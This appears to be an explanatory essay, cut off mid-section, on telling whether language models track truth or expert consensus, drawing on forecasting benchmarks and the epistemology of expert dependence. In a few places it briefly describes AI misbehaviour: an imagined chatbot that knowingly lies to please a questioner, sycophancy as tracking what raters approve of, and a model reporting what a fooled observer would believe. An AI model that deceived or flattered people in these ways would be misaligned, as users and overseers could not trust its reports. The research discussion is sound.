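# Telling whether a language model tracks truth or consensus, using questions that resolve later

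## The difference between following evidence and following opinion

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. They then adjust it using ratings from people who compare its answers and, in fields such as mathematics and code, automatic checks on whether an answer works. The model can then answer factual questions on almost any subject, and most of its answers to well-studied questions are correct.

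A model can answer a question correctly by weighing the evidence or by repeating what most informed people say, which is common in its training text and pleases its raters. When informed people are right, both methods give the same answer, so a high score on a test of settled facts does not show which one the model used. The methods give different answers only when informed people are wrong, and those cases matter most to anyone who hopes to use a model to check a profession's judgment.

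*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from the safety fellowship of the AI company Anthropic, gives the imaginary example of a clergyman in 1543 who asks a chatbot trained on church texts whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. One version of the chatbot reasons that Copernicus is probably right but that the clergyman would be angry to hear it, and answers no. A second reasons that the theory contradicts the Pope and must be false, and also answers no. A third reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope, and answers that Copernicus might be right, depending on how well his theory predicts new observations. The second version is not lying, so it would pass a test of honesty, and it would also pass any test that marked its answers against the official opinion of the day.

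*Consensus* means the prevailing opinion of a named group at a named time, such as a market price on a given morning, the median forecast of a crowd, or the published view of a body of experts. The group and the date both matter, since a view rejected in one century can be the consensus in another. An answerer is *truth-tracking* if it would give different answers were the facts, and the evidence for them, different. It is *consensus-tracking* if its answers change with prevailing opinion and not with the evidence behind that opinion.

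### How a model comes to give true answers

The researcher Owain Evans, writing when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, suggested that whether a model follows evidence or opinion depends on whether it writes out its reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought. He described this account as partly speculative. Evans thinks that a model that answers at once has usually not evaluated the evidence. It affirms Fermat's Last Theorem because encyclopedias and similar sources affirm it, and any justification it produces afterwards played no part in the answer. People do much the same, since few of the many who can state the theorem have been through the proof. When the model reasons first, the reasoning is more likely to cause the answer, although the written steps do not always match what produced it.

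Evans thinks the model does more than parrot when it answers immediately. It draws on many human answers at once, giving more weight to those that fit the context and those that resemble sources which led to true answers during the adjustment stage. This is something like a weighted vote among documents. It can be more accurate than most of the documents, as the average of a crowd's forecasts is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, but it fails where nearly all the documents share a mistake. Evans also considers this account incomplete, because models can solve unfamiliar problems in elementary mathematics without writing out any steps.

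*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines why a language model might favour the truth when its training documents contradict each other. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on text in which every mathematical problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability that the model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution exactly 50 percent of the combined probability.

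When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) put 59 percent on the correct side, while smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million model put 48.8 percent on the correct side, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50 to the length of the solutions. With one false rule of a different construction, 55.6 percent were on the correct side, so a false rule's consistency alone does not determine whether a model prefers the truth.

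Mistakes that different people make in different ways resemble the random condition, while a mistake shared by a whole profession is more like the consistent rule. Experiments on small models and artificial mathematics don't establish what happens in a large model trained on ordinary prose, but they give a reason to expect that learning to predict text filters out individual errors better than shared ones.

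Ratings add another kind of opinion, because raters can reward only what they find credible. The post *Truthfulness standards and credibility* concludes that a system optimised to meet a standard of truthfulness is really optimised for credibility. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as accurate tracking of the wrong target, since the model closely follows a real fact about the world, namely what its raters approve of.

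*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, describes a related problem. A model can predict when someone has tampered with a security camera, and the problem is how to train it to report the tampering. If it is trained on human answers, it might learn to report its own prediction, or it might learn to report what a person watching the screen would conclude. The two answers agree as long as the person is not fooled.

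Part of Evans's picture is now out of date. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier doubt that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, because they were now solving important open problems in mathematics. A model cannot produce a new proof by repeating the most common view in existing documents. But a model can check each step of a proof, and its skill at proving theorems does not show how it arrives at a forecast of an election.

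### Nozick's two conditions

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of a book from 1981, asked what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge. The answer was a pair of conditions on a person S who truly believes a claim p:

- if p were false, S would not believe p;
- if p were true, S would believe p.

Philosophers call the condition about falsehood "sensitivity" and the condition about truth "adherence". In *The resilience of sensitivity*, Becker and Black trace earlier forms of sensitivity to Fred Dretske in 1971 and Alvin Goldman in 1976. Both conditions concern only situations close to the actual one.

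Adherence adds a requirement even when p is true and S already believes it, as a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, which Nozick takes up, shows. A dictator is killed and the newspapers report it. Later all the country's media falsely deny it, and everyone who encounters the denial either believes it or suspends judgment. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. This person would not have believed the dictator was dead if he had lived, so the belief is sensitive. But a small change, such as a glance at a later edition, would have ended the belief. It is true by luck, and Nozick does not count it as knowledge.

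A model's answer or stated probability takes the place of a belief. Sensitivity requires that the model would not have affirmed the claim if the claim had been false and the evidence had differed accordingly. Adherence requires that it would still affirm a true claim if circumstances had differed a little, including what people were saying. A model whose training text ended just before a false retraction is in the same position as Harman's lucky reader.

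A forecaster that only copies experts can satisfy both conditions on many claims. If the experts follow the facts, they would not have believed p had it been false, and neither would their copier. Reynolds calls something close to this *derivative answerability*. A model can inherit the effect of corrections that people once made by checking claims against the world, without any route by which a new discrepancy could reach it. (Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, for any patterned support for getting things right.) The definition of consensus-tracking therefore needs its second half, because a copier can be distinguished from a forecaster that follows evidence only when the evidence changes before opinion does, or when opinion changes without new evidence.

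An evaluator cannot visit the nearby world in which p is false. The practical substitute is to collect many claims, some true and some false, and count how often the model affirms each sort. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *Undiscriminating Skepticism*, adds that the count should leave out the easy credit. Someone who rejects astrology among friends who all reject astrology may be good at weighing evidence, or may just be good at noticing what sounds odd to those friends. Yudkowsky therefore asks for this inequality, restricted to claims that the person's own circle does not accept:

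P(rejects the claim | the claim is false) > P(rejects the claim | the claim is true)

Yudkowsky gives the example of Project Blue Book, the US Air Force's inquiry into UFOs. As he recalls, it explained away a sighting of an experimental aircraft as the planet Venus. If an inquiry would have reached the same conclusion whatever was in the sky, its conclusion is not evidence against UFOs, even if there are none.

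### Four kinds of answerer

Suppose that an evaluator has 100 yes-or-no questions and that the consensus is right on 90 of them. Four imagined answerers sit the test.

The copier submits the consensus unchanged and scores 90. The random contrarian occasionally reverses the consensus, regardless of the evidence. The reasoner who weighs opinion treats the consensus as one piece of evidence and departs from it when the other evidence is strong enough. In this example, it departs 8 times, correcting 6 of the consensus's 10 errors and changing 2 of its 90 right answers to wrong ones. The reasoner who ignores opinion uses only the other evidence and, in this example, is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the consensus is right.

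| Answerer | Errors corrected (of 10) | Right answers spoiled (of 90) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Random contrarian, eight reversals | 0.8 on average | 7.2 on average | 83.6 on average |
| Reasoner who weighs opinion | 6 | 2 | 94 |
| Reasoner who ignores opinion | 8 | 18 | 80 |

The copier and the reasoner who weighs opinion give the same answer to 92 questions, and each gets 88 of those right. On the other 8, the reasoner gets 6 right and the copier gets 2. The four-point difference between their scores comes entirely from those 8 questions, however hard the other 92 were.

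Disagreeing with the consensus does not by itself raise a score. The random contrarian also departs from the consensus eight times, but the consensus is wrong on only one question in ten, so each reversal lowers the contrarian's score by 0.8 of a point on average. An answerer gains by disagreeing only if the consensus is wrong in more than half of the cases where they differ. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky (2009) similarly distinguishes people who reach an unpopular view by investigating the question from people who hold unpopular views out of habit. As he grants, most of what the majority believes is correct, so habitual disagreement usually leads to error.

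The reasoner that ignores opinion disagrees with the consensus on 80 percent of the questions where the consensus is wrong and on 20 percent of those where it is right, so its disagreements depend on the truth. Yet it scores ten points lower than the copier, because informed opinion is itself evidence and this reasoner doesn't use it. An evaluator who looked only at total scores could therefore rank a model that tracks the truth below one that copies the consensus without examining the questions.

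Eight disagreements are also a very small sample. A contrarian choosing eight questions at random would pick six or more of the ten errors only about once in 200,000 attempts, so the successful reasoner's choices almost certainly depend on something connected with the truth. The evidence that it is more accurate than the copier is much weaker. If each disagreement were as likely to hurt accuracy as to help it, six or more of the eight would still help about one time in seven.

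### Why the answer should arrive later

To fill in such a table, someone has to know which ten answers the consensus got wrong. Old questions don't work well because the consensus has usually been corrected since, so a model that copies the consensus of 2026 will agree with Copernicus. Tests of common misconceptions contrast popular errors with expert opinion, so a model can pass them by copying the experts. Yudkowsky proposed identifying reliable contrarians by first checking their answers to a few questions he regarded as certain. How well this works depends on whether the examiner is right about those questions, and physicists still debate one of his, whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

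Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid the difficulty, because later events determine the answer and no text contains it yet. A model's *training cutoff* is the date when its training data is said to end. *Resolution* means settling a question by a stated rule and source, such as the figure that a statistics office publishes on a given day. A *later-resolved question* is one whose answer became known only after the training cutoff, or after the evaluator recorded the model's forecast.

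An evaluator can also record the consensus on such questions before they resolve. On a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price implies a probability. A *superforecaster* is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

When a question resolves after the model answers it, the model can't succeed by remembering the outcome. It can still succeed by copying, because market prices and commentary exist before the event, and a model that repeats them will score about as well as they do. A high score also means little on its own. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a perfect record on questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, and that only a comparison between forecasters is informative.

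Models now do very well by that comparison. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, though the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

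ForecastBench shows entrants the market price on its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get on those questions by submitting that price unchanged, and finds that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better.

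## How much weight consensus deserves as evidence

Most ForecastBench entries do no better than the market price, so copying a good consensus is often sensible. To judge whether a model defers too much or too little, an evaluator needs a standard for how much deference the consensus deserves. Probability theory provides one for simple cases, but philosophers disagree about how to extend it to someone who has their own evidence, and about when a scientific consensus deserves near-certainty.

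### What one more agreeing expert adds

An expert's endorsement of a claim is evidence for it if the expert would be more likely to endorse the claim were it true than were it false. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

odds after the report = odds before × P(expert affirms | claim is true) / P(expert affirms | claim is false)

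An expert's *likelihood ratio* is the rate at which the expert affirms true claims divided by the rate at which the expert affirms false ones. Suppose an expert affirms 60 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. The ratio is 1.5, so a listener who began at even odds should move to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. If five such experts reach the same view independently, their ratios multiply to about 7.6 to 1, or 88 percent. If one expert did the work and four repeated the result, the listener should stay at 60 percent, because the repetitions add no evidence.

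Most real cases lie in between. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the general form for two experts, X and Y, who both affirm a claim. X's report counts in full. Y's report then multiplies the odds by a second fraction:

P(Y affirms | X affirms and the claim is true) / P(Y affirms | X affirms and the claim is false)

If Y blindly follows X, Y affirms whatever X affirms, so the numerator and denominator of the fraction both equal 1 and Y's report adds nothing. Goldman shows that Y also adds nothing when Y copies X only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, provided the rate is the same when X is right as when X is wrong. Such a person is a *non-discriminating reflector*. Y's agreement helps only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y agrees in 90 percent of the cases where X is right and in 75 percent of those where X is wrong, the second fraction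 is 1.2. The two reports together then favour the claim by 1.8 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 if they were independent.

Opinions can depend on each other without anyone copying. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes millions of people, who may never have met, who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut. Their method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. One other person uses an equally reliable method based on head movements. The millions judge a passing chicken male, and the one person judges it female. An onlooker should give each answer even odds, because the millions are all using the same method and it is no more reliable than the other. Barnett counts one opinion as completely dependent on another if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty.

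Complete independence needs a more careful definition, since two reliable people will often agree because both are reliable. Barnett therefore counts two opinions as independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other, both when we suppose the claim is true and when we suppose it is false.

A copied answer adds no independent evidence, even if the copying is partly random. Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who copies his neighbour Beth's exam answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is good at logic, Chad will be right more often than not, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty. But someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six.

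Some philosophers think this treatment undervalues followers' opinions. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and that dependent opinions are not always worthless. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett discusses, points out that a follower may have checked the leader's answer, or at least the leader's reliability, before following. The arithmetic can account for such checks. Suppose that Beth is right five times in six on yes-or-no questions, and that Chad copies her but catches half of her mistakes. If their answers still match, the odds that they are right rise from 5:1 to 10:1, or from 83 to 91 percent. An independent classmate as good as Beth would have raised the odds to 25:1. But once a listener knows that Chad has vetted Beth and approved of her, his copying adds nothing, because the evidence came from the vetting.

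Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, holds that a listener who hears experts' probabilities should aim to update on whatever evidence the experts updated on, which requires knowing how the experts are related. If two forecasters start at even odds and both reach 60 percent after reading the same document, a listener should say 60 percent. If each found separate and independent evidence instead, the listener should say 69 percent, which is higher than either forecast.

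### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting numbers dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. His theorem has two conditions:

- each voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half;
- the voters are right or wrong independently of each other.

When voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 68 percent of the time in a group of five and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101. The effect reverses when voters are more often wrong than right, so if each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority in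 a group of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the independence condition usually fails. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove common causes that affect their votes. Voters see the same witnesses, learn the same methods and sit in the same hot room. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

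Condorcet's independence condition is more plausible if it applies only with the jurors' shared circumstances held fixed, since jurors who heard the same witness may still make separate errors in judging the testimony. But the theorem then requires each juror to be right more often than not in every set of circumstances, even when the witness is a convincing liar, and no juror is that reliable. Dietrich (2008) concluded that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's conditions together.

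A later version of the theorem assumes only that voters are competent more often than they are incompetent, meaning that competence a given margin above one half is at least as common as competence the same margin below it. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability cannot exceed the probability that the shared evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way.

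Suppose that the evidence is sound on 90 percent of questions, and each expert then has an 80 percent chance of being right. On the other 10 percent the evidence is misleading, and each expert has only a 20 percent chance. A single expert is right 74 percent of the time, a majority of five 85 percent, and a majority of a million 90 percent. Adding another million experts would not help. The margin of the vote also does not show whether the evidence was sound, because in a large group about four-fifths of the experts back the winning answer either way.

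### The effective number of opinions

A simple formula expresses how much dependence costs. Suppose that *n* experts estimate some quantity, that their errors all have the same variance (a measure of spread), and that the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of a single estimate. Independent estimates would need a different number to reach the same precision:

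effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When opinions have a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent opinions approaches 1/*r* as the number of opinions grows, but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred opinions have the precision of 4.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above five.

| Correlation between errors | 5 opinions | 20 opinions | 100 opinions | Ceiling |
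|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind for estimates with normally distributed errors and found them "remarkably low". In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to language models acting as judges and found that nine judges amounted to two effective votes.

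The relevant correlation is between judges' errors. Two judges who accept every correct answer and reject every incorrect one will always agree, and a calculation that used the correlation between their verdicts would treat them as one judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes this mistake for models that judge the same item repeatedly. Pooling correct and incorrect items made the repeated judgments of two models that reason by default seem much more strongly correlated than those of the other models. The difference disappeared when the calculation treated correct and incorrect items separately.

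The effective number describes the precision of an average and is only a rough guide to how strong the evidence from a unanimous verdict is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If fourteen of them err independently, they will all be wrong on about one question in 20 million. This rises to about one in 2,000 when the hidden variable that drives their errors has a correlation of 0.2, and to about one in 66 when the correlation is 0.5. Someone who sees only the fourteen matching answers can't tell how correlated the advisers' errors are.

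### Finding out which experts to trust

Someone outside a field may have to judge how reliable and how independent its experts are. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use when two experts contradict each other: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and other ratings by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

The experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who cannot check most of the premises. The novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not, but a polished speaker can give this impression without knowing more. Evidence about the experts' interests is easier to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those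 with drug-company sponsors. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect, and it also makes the field's ratings of its own members less reliable.

The number of experts on each side matters only in combination with how reliable and independent they are. If one teacher's word favours a claim by 2 to 1, thirty disciples who repeat it still favour the claim by only 2 to 1. Three independent researchers of the same quality who reject the claim together count against it by 8 to 1. Goldman would not expect a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if creationists were more numerous, assuming that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

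Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about an expert, but a novice who could mark the expert's past answers would seem not to need the expert. His solution is that anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can judge today. In 2001 few people could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone who is there that day will know. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things has shown knowledge that the novice lacks. Questions that resolve later apply Goldman's solution to language models, and they also give the consensus a track record.

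### When the listener has evidence too

A language model that has read the evidence on a question usually has some basis for its own view. Unlike a novice with no opinion, who only has to weigh other people's opinions, the model also has to decide how much a contrary opinion should change that view.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) describes treating an adviser as a guru, which means deferring completely to the adviser's judgment. Roughly, you believe what the guru would believe if the guru also had your extra evidence. This is stricter deference than most people practise, but it differs from copying because it takes your extra evidence into account. Suppose a forecaster treats the market as a guru and knows of an inflation figure that came out after the last trade. The forecaster should give the price that the market would have reached if traders had known the figure.

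The other way is to treat an adviser as a peer, someone as likely as you to be right about the question. In David Christensen's standard example, from 2007, friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One confidently gets $43 each, and another, just as good at arithmetic, confidently gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Under Elga's *equal weight view*, when you learn of a disagreement, the probability you give to being right should be the one you would have given before working through the question, if you had imagined disagreeing in these circumstances. The rule also covers advisers who are better or worse judges than you, as Elga notes in the 2006 preprint of *Reflection and Disagreement*.

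Elga's main argument against favouring your own side in every dispute with a peer is that, after enough disputes, you could conclude from the disagreements alone that your peer makes most of the mistakes and that you are the better judge.

The details of the view are harder to settle. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009), by David Jehle and Branden Fitelson, finds that several natural ways of making it precise are untenable. Alastair Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, objects that under Elga's framework the final opinion can depend on the order in which someone learns of disagreements. Splitting the difference each time, a cruder rule than Elga's, shows how. Someone at 80 percent who meets a peer at 20 percent and then one at 60 percent goes to 50 and ends at 55. Meeting the same peers in the opposite order, the person goes to 70 and ends at 45.

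Thomas Kelly has a more basic objection. Suppose a body of evidence supports a claim to degree 0.2. Two peers study it, and one says 0.2 while the other says 0.8. The equal weight view moves both to 0.5, as if the evidence itself no longer mattered. *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (Kelly, 2010) holds that the original evidence still counts, so the person who read it correctly has less reason to move. Kelly also accepts that other people's opinions are evidence, and that as independent peers accumulate on one side, their opinions can outweigh almost all other evidence.

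The two views therefore differ most when there are few peers and the evidence is rich. Defenders of equal weight reply that someone who misread the evidence feels just as sure as someone who read it correctly, which makes Kelly's advice hard for either of them to follow. An evaluator is better placed, because they can count how often a model was right when it disagreed with the consensus over many resolved questions, and compare this with the model's stated confidence.

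### Authorities that replace one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argues for more deference than Elga does. She holds that the fact that a genuine authority believes something should replace a person's own reasons on the matter, whereas most philosophers would add it to them. She argues that if the authority is right more often than you are, you will tend to be right less often if you sometimes overrule it because of your own reasons than if you always defer.

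We can test this with the imagined reasoners from the previous section. One of them ignored opinion and was right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the consensus was right. Suppose this reasoner now also uses the consensus, which is right 90 percent of the time, and that the reasoner's own evidence is equally strong on every question. When the evidence and the consensus agree, the odds are 36 to 1 that they are right, a probability of 97 percent. When they disagree, the consensus is still more likely to be right, at 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. Always following the consensus therefore gives the best yes-or-no answers, as Zagzebski's argument implies. But someone who lets the consensus replace their own reasons will be 90 percent confident on every question, when they should be 97 percent confident on the 74 in 100 where the two agree and 69 percent confident on the other 26.

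The argument also weakens when the strength of one's own evidence varies. The reasoner who weighed opinion beat the consensus by disagreeing with it only when the contrary evidence was strong. Always deferring is the most accurate policy only for someone who cannot tell when the authority is likely to be wrong.

Lackey objects that someone who sets aside their own reasons and defers to an authority has no basis for rejecting an outrageous claim from that authority. A defender can answer that an outrageous claim is a sign that the speaker is not an authority on the subject. But to recognise the claim as outrageous, the person needs the same reasons they were supposed to have set aside.

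### When a scientific consensus rests on knowledge

A scientific consensus is hard to assess with the formulas alone, because nobody knows how correlated scientists' errors are. Several philosophers and historians have proposed signs an outsider can look for instead.

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), Boaz Miller looks for the best explanation of a consensus. Scientists may agree because they know something, or because they share a funder, a prejudice or a fear for their careers. Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold. First, the agreement must be real, in that the parties mean the same thing by their terms and share basic standards of evidence. Second, different lines of evidence must appear to converge on the conclusion. Third, the people who agree must be socially diverse, so that no single interest or background accounts for their agreement.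 Convergent evidence and diversity make it less likely that the consensus would have formed if the claim were false.

Finnur Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018) that a few dissenters can make a consensus more credible, because their presence suggests that the experts think for themselves. If 100 experts judge independently and each is right 90 percent of the time, about ten of them should be wrong on a given question, and all 100 would be right only about once in 38,000 questions. Unanimity among them would therefore be a reason to suspect that they were not independent. On an easy question, where each expert is almost certain to be right, unanimity would be unremarkable, so an outsider has to judge how hard the question was before drawing any conclusion from the absence of dissent.

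Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that science deserves trust because of the social process by which scientists examine each other's claims. On her account, agreement deserves trust when it comes from a diverse community that is open to criticism and has had time to criticise. Peter Vickers argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that a claim will survive if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists regard it as established fact and their community is large, international and diverse. His criterion is compatible with Dellsén's argument because it allows for a few dissenters and requires signs of independence among the rest.

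The history of science provides a counterargument. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan listed theories that were successful in their day but have since been abandoned, including the theories that heat is a fluid and that light travels through an ether. Laudan was arguing against inferring a theory's truth from its success, but his list is also evidence against inferring truth from agreement, since nineteenth-century physicists broadly accepted the ether. If past scientists were so often wrong about what they considered settled, present scientists may be too.

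A list of failures does not give a rate of failure, because it leaves out the claims that lasted. Many of Laudan's examples are theories about the hidden nature of things, so their record is little evidence about claims like "smoking causes cancer". Vickers can add that the physicists who accepted the ether were few by modern standards and came mostly from a handful of countries. But anyone who sets a standard after seeing which claims survived can choose one that the survivors meet. Stronger evidence will come from claims that meet Vickers's standard now and are tested by later research. Laudan's argument still shows that the probability of a firm consensus on a false claim is well above zero, and it varies with the field and the kind of claim.

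### The standard for a model

Even very frequent agreement with the consensus is not a fault in a model. If the model defers to reliable experts, its answers track the facts because theirs do. For example, if events that a market prices at 90 percent have happened about nine times in ten, a forecaster with no other evidence should adopt a price of 90 percent as their own probability.

A model should give a consensus more weight when the experts reached it independently and their field has a good record of prediction. Suppose that 90 percent of specialists accept each of two claims. The first is supported by separate laboratories, each with its own data, in a field whose earlier predictions mostly came true. The second rests on a single dataset that everyone has reanalysed, in a field with a poor record. If a model is equally confident of both claims, and no other evidence explains this, it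 is counting the experts without considering how independent or reliable they are. A model that discounts both claims equally because they are official makes the opposite error. A model that weighs consensus well should gain more confidence from five independent studies than from five news stories about one study, and it should lose confidence on learning that experts it had counted separately all relied on the same source.

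In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants in its model Claude, the company says it wants Claude's confidence to match evidence and sound reasoning, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Anthropic also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to.

These aims rule out a copier, but they don't settle how much evidence an official position provides. On the Bayesian account, a scientific body's position is part of the evidence, and its weight depends on how the body reached it and how often the body has been right. If "evidence" meant only studies and data, the principle would describe the reasoner who ignores opinion, who scored ten points below the copier.

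Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to a great many people at once and could make their views more alike. If many experts took their opinions from one model, their agreement would be little stronger evidence than the model's opinion alone, and an evaluator who compared the model with expert consensus would partly be comparing it with itself.

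## Choosing questions and recording what people believed

An evaluator needs clearly worded questions and a record of the consensus from before the answers were known. Both are hard to reconstruct afterwards, because people misremember what they expected and interpret vague questions in light of what happened.

A usable question names an event, a deadline and a source for the answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, asked whether North Korea would conduct a missile test from 1 February through 31 March 2026, and recorded a yes on 16 March. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected questions from Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, and had to exclude some that no outsider could answer, such as whether the question's author would smoke cannabis before 2026. Douven also excluded a question that would resolve in favour of whichever side had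 the most holders when trading closed. When opinion decides the answer, predicting the consensus is the same as being right, so the question cannot distinguish a model that tracks truth from one that tracks consensus. A question that a panel of experts will settle by vote has the same problem.

Some questions turn out to be unusable even after careful drafting. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the forecasting platform Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in one tournament for AI systems. An evaluator should write down the grounds for annulment beforehand, since someone who has seen the forecasts could otherwise drop the questions with embarrassing forecasts.

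### Four measures of consensus

| Measure | Whose opinion it reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | People willing to trade, weighted by how much they stake | A thinly traded price can be out of date |
| Crowd median | Everyone who answered, each counted once | Old forecasts may remain after the news has changed |
| Expert survey | The specialists who replied | Organisers seldom repeat it, and it takes time to collect |
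| Most common view in published text | Whoever writes most and is most often repeated | Few texts state a probability |

Market prices are the easiest to date, because platforms log every trade. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But prices exist only where people want to trade. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* counts 2,821 markets on serious risks on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, with $3.8 billion in trades, an average of about $1.3 million per market but a median of only $82,000. A dispute between scientific theories may have no market.

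Groups of forecasters can differ sharply from a market on the same day. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that on 26 October the superforecasters gave the Democrat in Kansas a 52 percent chance, while Polymarket's price was 38 percent. A week later the figures were 55 and 53 percent. In Iowa, the superforecasters were at 52 percent and Polymarket at 43 percent on the eve of the election. Democrats won both seats. Sixteen races on one night are weak evidence that the superforecasters are better, but an evaluator who had recorded only their forecasts would have mistaken someone copying Polymarket in late October for a dissenter.

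Expert surveys cover subjects that markets don't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters that ran from June to October 2022. Because the forecasts were collected over months, the consensus has no single date. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so an evaluator can't assume that the experts' forecasts are harder to beat than the superforecasters'.

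The view most common in published text is probably the closest measure of what a model without web search could be copying, but it is also the hardest to record. An evaluator could gather articles from before the forecast date, count the independent sources behind them, and note which outcome each source expects. Suppose the press treats a candidate as the clear favourite while traders give her a 45 percent chance. A model that copied the press might forecast 75 percent, and an evaluator who recorded only the market price would mistake this for independent judgment.

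The choice of consensus measure can determine a study's result. Douven recounts that Schoenegger and colleagues found the median forecast of 12 language models statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people on 31 tournament questions. Douven's own models did far worse than a market. He attributes the difference to the tournament crowd making its forecasts at a single point in time, while traders keep revising theirs as news arrives and as they see one another's bets. The safest approach is to record several measures of consensus and name the main one in advance.

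### Dating the consensus to match the model

A market price reflects the news of its day, so its date needs to match the end of the model's information. For a model that answers from memory, that date is its training cutoff. For one that can search the web, it is the moment of the forecast. A later price will make a model that reasons well look ignorant, because the price reflects news the model hasn't seen. If the price is too old, a model that has merely read later news will look perceptive.

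In July 2026 Douven published a study that made the comparison both ways. It tested 15 models on 208 Manifold questions that had resolved between June 2024 and March 2026 and had each attracted at least 75 traders. The models could not search and were told to think briefly and give a probability. Douven used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

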